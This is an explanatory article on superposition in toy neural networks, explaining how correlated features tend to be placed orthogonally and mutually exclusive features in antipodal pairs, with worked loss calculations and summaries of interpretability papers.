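# How Correlated and Anticorrelated Features Change the Geometry of Superposition

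## Superposition, the toy model, and what correlation between features means

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a passage being in French or a photograph containing a dog. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute and how, arrived at the idea of superposition because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If a layer with a thousand dimensions represents many thousands of features, some of them must share dimensions and can interfere with one another.

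Which features share dimensions, and at what angle, depends on which of them occur together in the data. Much of what researchers know about this goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could see how the networks represented each one. Later work has revised part of their account, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is incomplete for realistic, correlated data. But the later work mostly keeps the same small network and vocabulary, so this section explains both.

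### Directions, overlap and interference

We start by assuming that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

In two dimensions, suppose feature A is represented by an arrow of length 1 pointing east, (1, 0), and feature B by an arrow of length 1 pointing north, (0, 1). An input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 then lands on the point (0.6, 0.3). The dot product of that point with A's arrow recovers the value of A. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6. For two arrows of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions (antipodal). Because A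 and B are orthogonal, B's presence doesn't affect the readout of A.

A third feature, C, has to overlap with A or B, because no direction on the sheet is orthogonal to both. If C points north-east, an input with C at 1 and nothing else gives a readout of about 0.71 for both A and B, though neither is active. If C points west, the same input gives −1 for A and 0 for B. These unwanted contributions from other active features are called interference, which is positive in the north-east case and negative in the west case.

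An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer that represents more than m features must have some overlap between them. Elhage and colleagues point out that this overlap can be small, because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many almost orthogonal directions, and that small overlaps matter less when features are rarely active.

Prieto and colleagues count overlapping features as superposed only if some decoder, a rule for turning activations back into feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts this definition and cautions against inferring superposition from individual neurons. Rotating the A and B arrows together by 45 degrees makes each neuron (each coordinate) respond to both features, but the arrows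 stay at right angles and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence of superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions.

### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues call their main toy the ReLU output model. Its input is a vector x of n numbers, and each number xᵢ is one feature. With probability 1 − p the feature is zero. Otherwise its value comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The probability p of being nonzero is the feature's density (Elhage and colleagues write it as 1 − S, where S is sparsity). The network squeezes the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

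h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same column both to write the feature and to read it, since the second step applies W transposed. The vector b holds one adjustable constant per feature, the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error small, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters assign to each feature:

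L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Written out for a single feature, the restored value is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal, the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference. The n-by-n table WᵀW therefore contains everything about the arrangement of features that affects the loss, and Elhage and colleagues mostly display that table rather than W. Its diagonal entries are squared lengths, near 1 for a feature that the network represents and near 0 for one that it has dropped. The other entries are dot products between pairs of directions. In one model with n = 20, m = 5, and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next, the table without superposition had ones on the diagonal for the five most important features and zeros everywhere else. The bias was zero for those five features. For each of the other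 fifteen, it equalled the feature's average value, which is the best available guess when the network keeps no information about the feature.

The ReLU lets the network store more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues show this in the smallest case, two independent features in one dimension, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features are stored in opposite directions, so h is the first minus the second. If only the first is active, h is 1. The first then reads as 1 and the second as −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. The scheme fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p², because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. As p shrinks, the share of each feature's variance that this decoder explains tends to 1, while the best linear decoder, one without the ReLU, explains only half however rare the features are.

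The next case has three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, whatever its value. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can tell that input from one with no active features.

A ReLU passes positive interference through unchanged, but a negative bias can cancel it if the interference is small. For example, a stray contribution of 0.1 plus a bias of −0.1 gives 0. The same bias also subtracts 0.1 from the feature's output when the feature is present, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained models partly compensate by lengthening the feature directions.

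They also split the loss according to how many features are active at once, which makes the role of the ReLU plain. With independent features of density p, a particular set of k active features has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so when p is small the inputs with no active feature or just one account for most of the loss. For a single active feature with value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

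The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the cost of interference. In the corresponding formula for a linear network the second sum contains the plain squares (wⱼ·wᵢ)², so overlap costs something whatever its sign, and it never pays to represent more than m features. With the ReLU, negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is active. (The mathematics has firmed up since: Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight when features are very sparse, though for activation functions that are powers.)

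When all features are independent, equally important and equally sparse, training arranges them in regular shapes. Over a wide range of densities, models with n = 400 and m = 30 settled on antipodal pairs, two features to an axis. At other densities, Elhage and colleagues found triangles and pentagons (three or five features in a plane) and tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions). The separate shapes lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere. They suspected that some of this is peculiar to the toy model, but it provides a baseline for the geometry when nothing in the data favors pairing any one feature with any other.

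### PCA, the linear alternative

The other baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear way to compress n numbers into m. If the data is plotted as a cloud of points, one per input, the first principal component is the direction along which the cloud spreads most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA keeps the first m components and discards the rest.

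Without the ReLU, the toy model can do no better than PCA, and Prieto and colleagues set out that its optimal WᵀW is the projection onto the first m principal components. The ReLU model also behaves this way when its features are dense, but departs from it as they become sparse. PCA and superposition are both ways of handling more features than dimensions, but PCA depends only on the features' variances and pairwise covariances, while superposition in the ReLU model depends on how often features are active together.

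### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

That difference matters for the word "correlated", which has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in ordinary statistics.

The features in a correlated set are either all zero, with probability 1 − p, or all active, with probability p. When they are active, each feature takes its own value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an idealised image classifier, in which fur, ears and eyes appear together because they belong to animals, and corners, windows and doors appear together because they belong to buildings. In this idealisation, an image can have a lot of fur and not much ear, but it can't have fur without ears.

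In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. The whole set is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the experimenters pick one feature at random, give it a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and leave the others at zero. Each feature in a set of two therefore has a density of p/2. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) calls such features "mutually exclusive" and extends the idea to multiple groups, where features within a group exclude each other but the groups are independent. The days of the week would form such a group if each text mentioned only one of them.

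The two kinds of set differ in more than the sign of their correlation coefficients, as a short calculation shows. The calculation is an illustration and is not taken from the papers.

In a correlated pair, each feature has mean p/2 and variance p/3 − p²/4. The product of the two averages p/4, since both are active with probability p and each then averages ½. The covariance is therefore p/4 − p²/4, and dividing by the variance gives a correlation coefficient of 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which is about 0.73 at p = 0.1. In a mutually exclusive pair whose set is active with probability p, each feature has mean p/4 and variance p/6 − p²/16. The product of the two is always zero, so the covariance is −p²/16 and the coefficient is −3p/(8 − 3p). At p = 0.1 that is about −0.04, which most people reading a table of correlations would take for zero.

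The reason is that two sparse features spend nearly all their time at zero together, and the coefficient counts that as agreement. What happens on the rare active inputs barely moves it. Here are the same pairs sorted by what is actually active, with two independent pairs for comparison (again an illustration):

| Pair of features | Neither active | Exactly one active | Both active | Correlation coefficient |
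|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated set, p = 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Independent, density 0.1 each | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0 |
| Exclusive set, active with probability 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | −0.04 |
| Independent, density 0.05 each | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 0 |

The "both active" column matters most here because two features stored in opposite directions interfere with each other's readout only when they are active together. The exclusive pair is never active together, and the independent pair just below it is active together on only one input in 400, so unrelated sparse features are already decent candidates for sharing an axis. But a coefficient of zero doesn't guarantee that two features are rarely active together. If p = 1 in the correlated pair, the coefficient is also exactly zero, even though both features are active on every input.

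Mutual exclusion matters more in larger sets of features. If ten independent features each have a density of 0.1, two or more are active on about 26% of inputs. If the ten are mutually exclusive and one is always active, this never happens, yet the correlation coefficient between any two is still only about −0.08.

PCA has the same limitation, since it uses only variances and covariances. When PCA reduces the correlated pair from the table to one dimension, it keeps their sum, which preserves about 86% of the variance. For the exclusive pair, it keeps their difference, which preserves only 52%, barely better than dropping one feature. But this difference is exactly the antipodal arrangement, and with proper scaling followed by a ReLU, it allows both features to be recovered without error because they are never active together.

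### The order of preferences

Elhage and colleagues trained small models on such sets, most of them with m = 2 so that the directions could be drawn on a page, and inferred what they called "a kind of 'order of preferences'". An arrangement is "preferred" in this sense if training tends to reach it, usually because its loss is lower. They said that they were far from a comprehensive theory of how unequal or correlated features are arranged, and that they were much less confident that the geometric results would carry over to real networks than that superposition itself would.

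When there is enough room, the network represents correlated features orthogonally, in separate subspaces where they do not interfere. Otherwise, it places them as close together as possible. The angle between them is then less than 90 degrees, so each feature adds to the readout of the others instead of subtracting from it. If there is too little room to keep the features separate, the network merges them into their principal component, a single direction for their combined value, and loses the differences between them. Anticorrelated features share a subspace when superposition is necessary, where they interfere negatively and ideally form an antipodal pair.

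## Why features that rarely occur together share a direction

The last of these tendencies, to represent mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, follows almost directly from the reconstruction loss. Negative overlap adds no loss when only one feature is active, and mutually exclusive features are never active together.

### What overlap costs

Suppose two features, A and B, have directions of length 1 with dot product g, and both biases are zero. When A is active with value a and B is inactive, the network outputs ReLU(ga) for B. A negative g therefore causes no error, but a positive g causes a squared error of g²a². This error averages g²/3, because a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and so a² averages 1/3.

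When both features are active, with values a and b, and their directions have dot product g, the readings are ReLU(a + gb) and ReLU(b + ga). Both readings are distorted whether g is positive or negative. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the readings are 0.45 and 0 when g = −0.5, and 0.75 and 0.6 when g = +0.5.

If A and B usually occur together, however, positive overlap has a compensating benefit, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other. Training can then shorten the two directions so that each feature's interference supplies part of the other's reading.

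### Two features in one dimension

How often must two features occur together before positive overlap is the better choice? The smallest case gives a definite number. (The calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the papers.)

A network with a single hidden dimension has to store two features, A and B. The probability that both are active is q, and the probability that exactly one is active is r. Active features take independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. Biases are zero, so an input with no active feature adds nothing to the loss.

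In the antipodal arrangement, W = [1, −1] and the hidden value is a − b. When only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. When both are active and a is larger than b, the network outputs a − b for A and 0 for B, so each output is too low by b. The same holds with the roles reversed, which makes the squared error twice the square of the smaller value. If a and b are independent and uniform on [0, 1], that square averages 1/6, and the average squared error is 1/3 when both features are active. Both are active with probability q, so the average over all inputs is q/3.

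In the merged arrangement, the two features share one direction. With W = [1, 1], both readings would be a + b, which is too high. The best choice is the unit vector W = [1/√2, 1/√2], which makes both readings the average, (a + b)/2. If both features are active, each reading misses by half the difference between a and b, so the total squared error is (a − b)²/2. This averages 1/12, since (a − b)² averages 1/6. If only A is active, both readings are a/2, which is too low for A and too high for B, whose true value is zero. The total squared error is then a²/2, which averages 1/6. The overall expected squared error is **q/12 + r/6**.

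The antipodal pair is cheaper when

q/3 < q/12 + r/6, or 3q < 2r,

which means that q/(q + r) is below 2/5. Opposite directions win unless both features are active in more than 40% of the cases in which either is.

A third option is to keep one feature and drop the other. If the two are equally common, that costs q/3 + r/6, which is never less than the antipodal cost. Here are the three options for the kinds of pair introduced earlier, at p = 0.1:

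| Pair of features | Both active (q) | Exactly one active (r) | Antipodal | Merged | One dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive set, active with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Independent, density 0.1 each | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Correlated set, p = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.033 |

For the correlated pair, the antipodal arrangement does no better than throwing one feature away.

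The 40% threshold depends on these assumptions. It rises to about 41% if the antipodal directions can be longer than 1, which slightly helps when both features are active. The distribution of values matters more. If features are only ever 0 or 1, the merged direction recovers both features perfectly when they occur together, and the threshold falls to 20%. For independent binary features with density p, Shi and colleagues find a total error of 2p² for the antipodal code and p for dropping a feature. The antipodal code is therefore better than dropping a feature when p is below one half, but once merging is also an option, the antipodal code is best only up to a density of one third.

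Elhage and colleagues studied the same problem of storing two features in one dimension, but with independent features, varying their density and the importance of the second one. They compared formulas for the loss of three arrangements, the antipodal one and the two that drop a feature, and also trained ten models at each setting. In both the formulas and the trained models, the best arrangement switched abruptly. In the illustration, if the first feature has importance 1 and the two are equally common, storing the second opposite the first beats dropping it when the second's importance exceeds q/(q + r), the same share as before. Any importance above zero is enough if the features never occur together, while independent features of density 0.1 require the second to have about 5% of the first one's importance.

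The three formulas left out merging, which Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, described in a comment published with the paper. He solved the expected loss exactly for two independent features in one dimension, without biases, and plotted it over all possible weights. When the features were dense and both important, the loss was lowest with both weights near 1/√2. He called this the "confused feature" regime. The illustration gives a similar result. Two independent features of density p are both active on a share p/(2 − p) of the inputs where either is, and this share passes 40% at a density of about 0.57. Merging therefore requires only that features are often active together, which dense features are even without correlation. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two minima, and noted that the lower one can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction, so a training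 run can end in the worse arrangement.

### Choosing partners when there are many axes

Elhage and colleagues tested the prediction for exclusive features in slightly larger models, with two pairs of anticorrelated features in two dimensions (n = 4, m = 2). The trained models placed the two features of each pair at opposite ends of an axis. If the two axes are at right angles, the loss is exactly zero, because features in the same pair never occur together and features in different pairs have a dot product of zero.

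Trained weights can come very close to this ideal. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, includes a toy model in which two pairs of features have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999.

The four-feature experiment is an instance of a general problem. Suppose n = 2m and the features are sparse enough that most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. To reconstruct those inputs perfectly at every value between 0 and 1, the model needs directions of length 1, zero biases and no positive dot products between different directions. These conditions leave little freedom in how the directions can be arranged.

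We can choose one direction, w, and subtract from every other direction its component along w. Any two of the others, u and v, had zero or negative dot products with w, so the product (u·w)(v·w) is zero or positive. The subtraction lowers u·v by this product, so it cannot make u·v positive. Only −w can become zero. This leaves the same problem with one fewer dimension and at most two fewer directions. One dimension has room for at most two directions, so m dimensions have room for at most 2m.

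To reach 2m, the set must contain the opposite, −w, of every direction w. Any other direction's dot products with w and −w must both be zero or less. Since they are negatives of each other, both are zero, so that direction is orthogonal to w. The directions therefore form m axes at right angles, with a feature at each end.

The loss now depends only on which features share an axis. Features on different axes do not interfere, and each axis adds to the loss a third of the probability that its two features are active together. The loss is therefore lowest when the features are paired so that these probabilities have the smallest sum. Four features can be paired in 3 ways, six in 15, and twenty in more than 650 million.

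The preference is lopsided, as some arithmetic for p = 0.1 shows (again an illustration):

| Features at the two ends of an axis | Both active | Cost of the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of one correlated set | 10% | 0.033 |
| Members of two different correlated sets | 1% | 0.0033 |
| Members of two different exclusive pairs | 0.25% | 0.0008 |
| The two members of one exclusive pair | 0% | 0 |

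With two correlated pairs and two axes, putting correlated partners on the same axis gives a total loss of 0.067. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.133, so this arrangement gives up half the possible reduction in loss. With two exclusive pairs, putting exclusive partners on different axes gives a loss of 0.0017, which is 2.5% of the 0.067 loss from always outputting zero.

Opposing two correlated features raises the loss by p/3, while failing to pair two exclusive ones raises it by p²/12, so the ratio between the two increases grows as features become rarer. The first is 40 times as large at p = 0.1 and 400 times as large at p = 0.01. Training therefore strongly favors pairing exclusive features only when they are dense. If exactly one member of each exclusive pair is always active, putting features from different pairs on the same axis makes them collide on a quarter of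 inputs and raises the loss by 0.083 per axis.

In a larger network, a sparse feature almost never occurs together with a great many other features. Sharing an axis with one of these results in barely more loss than sharing it with a feature that never occurs at the same time. Finding strongly correlated features in opposite directions would therefore be much stronger evidence against the theory than failing to find mutually exclusive features on shared axes.

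Another of Elhage and colleagues' models fits the prediction. They trained networks to represent six features in three dimensions. The features formed two sets of three, with correlations within each set. Training took several routes, but a strong attractor was an octahedron, with the features at the ends of three perpendicular axes and each axis holding one feature from each set. Of the 15 ways to divide the six features into opposite pairs, 6 avoid pairing correlated features in this way.

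Whether antipodal pairs appear also depends on the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders of different widths on correlated data. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle that followed the top principal components. With six or more, they formed antipodal pairs instead. As the width approached the number of inputs, the pairs disappeared and the features became orthogonal. The pairing argument therefore applies only to the middle of that range, where there are too few dimensions for each feature to have its own axis but enough for each pair to share one.

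### More exclusive features than ends of axes

The limit of 2m applies even if no two features are ever active together. With three such features in one dimension, two must point the same way, so whenever one of those is active, the other appears active too. Exclusion can't prevent this interference, because it occurs when only one feature is active.

Elhage and colleagues showed this limit in a model trained on five independent features of unequal importance in two dimensions. At a density of 0.2, the model represented the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. At a density of 0.1, it represented all five as a pentagon, with some positive interference. In another experiment, they started with five equally important features of density 0.05 in a regular pentagon and made one feature rarer. The other directions first moved towards it, and then, below some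 density, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs with the rare feature at zero.

A network can thus represent more than 2m features, but only with some error. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated this error for the extreme case, in which exactly one feature is active on every input. They derived a closed-form expression for the loss and proved that certain regular polygons in the plane are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. For six features in two dimensions, a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.0687. Giving the omitted feature a small positive bias lowers the loss to 0.0618, and a hexagon that represents all six features lowers it to 0.0482.

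None of these is zero, as the limit requires. Two antipodal pairs would represent four of the six features perfectly, but their formula gives that arrangement a loss of 0.111, or 0.097 with the best biases for the two dropped features. Both are higher than the loss from representing all six features imperfectly.

Minimizing the formula for the hexagon gives each direction a squared length of about 1.75 and each bias a value of about −0.62. The network then outputs zero for any feature whose value is below about 0.35. An active feature produces a false output for a neighboring feature only if its value exceeds about 0.71. The bias therefore removes most of the positive interference, but it also removes the weakest occurrences of every feature.

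Training also passes through other arrangements before it reaches the lowest-loss polygon. Chen and colleagues found that the loss often stays level, then drops suddenly as the directions rearrange. Earlier arrangements have a higher loss but are simpler, by a measure that roughly counts the parameters a solution fixes. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three more parameters (two coordinates and a bias). A run stopped on one of these plateaus can show fewer features than the network would eventually hold.

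All of this assumes that an active feature can take any value between 0 and 1. If it is always exactly 1, the limit disappears, and any number of exclusive features fits in two dimensions. The following construction is an illustration. Space the k directions evenly around a circle, with an angle θ = 360°/k between neighbors. Give each direction the squared length R = 1/(1 − cos θ), and each feature the bias −R cos θ. The active feature then reads

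R − R cos θ = 1.

The active feature's two neighbors on the circle have a dot product of R cos θ with it, so the bias brings their outputs to exactly 0. Features farther around the circle have smaller dot products, so their values are negative after the bias is added, and the ReLU sets them to 0. With five or more features, the bias is negative, so an input with no active features also gives all zeros.

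Fitting more mutually exclusive features into one plane requires longer directions. Twelve features, such as the months of the year, need directions with a squared length of about 7.5 and a bias of about −6.5. A hundred features need a squared length of about 507. With directions this long, small departures from a value of 1 cause large errors in the output. In the twelve-feature circle, an active feature with value 0.9 produces an output of 0.25, and any value below 0.87 produces zero. With a hundred features, that cutoff is 0.998. A penalty on large weights or noise in the hidden layer would also count against long directions, but the toy model has neither. The useful number of exclusive features per plane therefore depends on how close their values are to binary, which correlation coefficients don't measure.

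### How the result depends on the loss

The argument for opposite directions assumes that the loss uses squared error and counts every feature on every input. Both are choices, and different ones would change how the features are arranged.

In the basic model each feature has a fixed importance, but a real network may need a feature only in some contexts. *Conditional importance in toy models of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, investigates this variation. Suppose two features, A and B, share one dimension, and neither matters when both are present. Errors on those inputs then carry no weight, so the q/3 term disappears and the antipodal arrangement adds no loss. For the purposes of the loss, A and B are mutually exclusive, even if they often occur together. Which features will share an axis therefore depends on what the network uses them for as well as on the data statistics.

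The power to which the loss raises each error also matters, because a higher power favors spreading the error over many features. With squared error, one error of 1 counts about as much as ten errors of 0.3 (1 versus 0.9). With fourth powers, the large error still counts as 1, but the ten small ones add up to only 0.08. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found this effect in networks with more features than neurons. Networks trained with squared error reached what the paper calls a naive solution, in which they learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With every larger exponent tried, from 2.5 to 8, the features shared neurons and had nearly equal errors. The spread of the per-feature errors, relative to their mean, was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the larger exponents.

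These networks had to share neurons for computation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to storage in the ReLU output model. In that model, a higher power in the loss can make antipodal pairs less favorable. In the two-feature calculation, using fourth powers lowers the threshold from 40% to about 17%, because a merged direction makes two moderate errors, while the antipodal pair may make larger ones. Features that never occur together still belong in opposite directions, since that arrangement has zero loss under any power. Independent features would start to merge at a density of about 0.29 instead of 0.57.

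The form of the output matters for a similar reason. In another comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, Kshitij Sachan of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported that the boundaries between when a model drops features and when it makes them share a direction looked quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a model with a quadratic objective that favors one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms separate small shapes.

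The largest change comes from a loss that scores only active features, so false readings of inactive features don't add to it. For exclusive features, this removes the preference for opposite directions. Any arrangement of length-1 directions gives the active feature its correct value, even if a hundred features share one direction. The network doesn't need a ReLU for this, and the limit of 2m no longer applies. If features can occur together, there is again some reason to separate them, because active features interfere with each other's readings. In the two-feature case, antipodal directions give a lower loss than a shared direction only if both features are active in fewer than 16% of the cases where either is.

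A loss that ignores inactive features probably doesn't test superposition at all. If a hundred features share one direction, all hundred readings are identical, so the activations can't show which feature is active. Storing many features is easy when the loss doesn't penalize false readings. The difficulty is storing them so that later layers can read each one with little interference, which this loss doesn't test.

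Later layers may have their own ways of removing interference, and sometimes only the strongest reading matters. With twelve length-1 directions spaced evenly around a circle, the active feature reads as its own value and its neighbors read as 87% of it. The largest reading therefore always identifies the right feature, without a ReLU or longer directions. Classifiers and language models also train on cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct answer. That probability falls when the scores of wrong answers rise, so false readings that raise those scores still increase the loss.

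## Orthogonal placement of correlated features when there is room

In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the features of a correlated set ended up at right angles to each other as long as the network had room. If they had pointed in opposite directions, they would have cancelled each other out on every input where they occurred.

### Two correlated pairs in a plane

The smallest experiment has n = 4 and m = 2, like the one with exclusive pairs, but the features within each pair are now correlated. One pair is A₁ and A₂, and the other is B₁ and B₂. Elhage and colleagues trained several models, which again used two perpendicular axes with a feature at each end. This time each axis held one A and one B, so A₁ was at right angles to A₂, and B₁ to B₂.

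With this arrangement, the network makes errors only when both pairs are active. For example, when A₁ is 0.6, A₂ is 0.3, B₁ is 0.2 and B₂ is 0.9, the hidden vector is (0.4, −0.6), and the network outputs 0.4 for A₁, 0.6 for B₂ and zero for the other two.

By the cost rule from the previous section, an axis shared by two members of one pair costs p/3, and an axis shared by members of different pairs costs p²/3. The first cost is 1/p times the second, a factor of 20 at p = 0.05. (This calculation and the others in this section are illustrations and come from none of the papers, except where one is named.)

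Why right angles, though, and not 80 or 100 degrees? Take a set of k features whose directions form the matrix W_S, and an input x on which only this set is active. With zero biases, the network reproduces the values exactly if

W_SᵀW_S x = x.

If the features take independent values, the vectors x that occur span all k dimensions, so the equation can hold for every input only if W_SᵀW_S is the identity. Every direction in the set then has length 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is zero. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives the same condition for a simple kind of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder and decoder share one set of length-1 directions and have no biases. The paper also calculates how one small training step affects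 two active features that overlap. To first order, the step reduces their squared overlap unless the two features contribute the same vector, in which case the overlap stays the same. This effect comes from inputs where both features are active, so it is stronger for features that often occur together.

The argument assumes that the two features can take different values. If A₁ and A₂ were always equal, as they are for two binary features that always occur together, x would always be a multiple of (1, 1), and a single shared direction would satisfy the equation just as well. Correlated activity is therefore a reason to give features separate directions only if their values still differ.

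Whether two dimensions have room for the orthogonal arrangement also depends on how dense the pairs are. The alternative is to give each pair one axis and store only its combined value, which gives a loss of p/12 per pair, or p/6 in total. The orthogonal arrangement has a total loss of 2p²/3, which is lower when p is below one quarter. At p = 0.05, the total loss is 0.0083 with combined values and 0.0017 with the orthogonal arrangement.

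### Twenty features in ten dimensions

The result could be a peculiarity of small models, since a plane allows so few arrangements. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a larger model on two sets of ten correlated features, with n = 20 and m = 10. They found from its WᵀW that the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to one another, even though the model as a whole had to be in superposition. They called this a "local almost-orthogonal basis", meaning a set of directions that looks almost free of superposition when taken by itself.

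If the features within each set are exactly orthogonal, the total overlap is the smallest that twenty features in ten dimensions can have. Shi and colleagues measure total overlap by squaring the dot product of every feature with every other feature and adding the results. They show that for any n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, this sum is at least n(n − m)/m, which for this experiment is 20 × 10/10 = 20. When each set is orthogonal, the ten directions of set B form a complete set of perpendicular axes for the space, so the squared dot products of any A direction with them sum to 1, by Pythagoras. The same holds for each B direction with set A, so the twenty features together give exactly 20. All of this overlap is between features from different sets, which are rarely active together.

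When the features within each set are orthogonal, we can still rotate the whole B basis relative to the A basis without changing any angle within either set. The loss depends strongly on this rotation.

Zero error when only one set is active requires that no A direction have a positive dot product with any B direction. As the previous section showed, twenty such directions fit into ten dimensions only as opposite pairs on perpendicular axes, so each B direction must be the exact opposite of one A direction. The two-pair experiment had this form, and so did the octahedron that Elhage and colleagues often found with two sets of three features. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten A features with ten B features, and all are equally good.

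The loss depends heavily on how the two bases are oriented relative to each other. At p = 0.05, opposite directions give an expected loss of 10p²/3, or 0.008. If the B basis has a random orientation, the loss is about 0.17, because whenever one set is active, the network also outputs strong values for features of the other. Leaving out one of the two sets gives about the same loss, 0.167. Adjusting the biases would reduce the loss from a random orientation slightly. To benefit much from storing both sets, a network therefore has to align the two bases with each other as well as keep each one orthogonal.

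### How far the arrangement scales

A real layer would have to represent very many sets of features, and they cannot all be placed opposite one another. How much would they interfere without any particular arrangement?

Suppose k features of one orthogonal set are active, and consider an inactive feature whose direction is random with respect to them. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, uses such random directions, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives the typical cosine between two of them as proportional to 1/√m. More exactly, the squared cosine averages 1/m. The square of an active value averages 1/3. The k contributions have random signs, so their squares add, and the reading that leaks onto the inactive feature has a typical size of

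√(k/3m).

With ten active features in ten dimensions (k = m = 10), the leakage is 0.58, which is larger than the average value of an active feature (0.5). With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.06. The leakage depends only on the ratio of k to m, so 100 active features in 1,000 dimensions leak as much as ten in 100, about 0.18.

A bias of −0.12, twice the typical leak of 0.06, keeps the inactive feature's output at zero on about 98% of such inputs and only modestly reduces its output when it is present. With k = m, the same margin would need a bias of about −1.15. No feature of length 1 could overcome that bias, because the largest possible value is 1.

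If several sets are active at once, k must include all of their features. Five active sets of ten features in 1,000 dimensions leak about 0.13. The estimate therefore limits the total number of active features, so keeping each set small does not help if an ordinary input activates hundreds of sets.

The other option is to arrange the sets so that the leaks are negative and the ReLU removes them. No two directions can then have a positive dot product, so the limit from the previous section applies and m dimensions hold at most 2m features. The experiment with twenty features in ten dimensions is exactly at that limit, so a third set of ten would cause some positive leaks however it was oriented.

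Partial arrangements can still help in a wide layer. Active values are always positive and average ½, so much of the leak from a given set of features is a fixed amount that recurs whenever the set is active. A direction orthogonal to the sum of the set's directions receives none of this fixed part, which halves the typical leak, from 0.06 to 0.03 for ten features in 1,000 dimensions. This requires one orthogonality condition per set instead of one per feature.

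So the clean toy result can carry over to larger networks in two cases. In the first, few features are active at once compared with the network's width, so interference is small under almost any arrangement. In the second, the network stores at most about two features per dimension. Researchers usually suppose that language models store far more than that, so the first case is more relevant.

### The local non-superposition assumption

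Elhage and colleagues suggested that if the larger experiment's result holds in real neural networks, it might justify a "local non-superposition" assumption. Under this assumption, the active features for some narrow kinds of input are not in superposition with one another. Researchers could then use methods such as PCA on those inputs, although superposition makes such methods hard to justify in general.

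PCA returns at most m directions, all at right angles, so it cannot return twenty overlapping directions in ten dimensions. But if a researcher collects only inputs on which set A is active, there are only ten directions to find and they are at right angles, so these constraints are not a problem.

Even then, PCA can find the space that the features span without finding the individual features. In the toy data, every active feature has the same variance, 1/12, so when set A is always on, the activations vary equally in all ten directions and PCA may return any ten perpendicular axes. If the sample also includes inputs where the set is off, the first component is the sum of all ten features and the other nine are again arbitrary.

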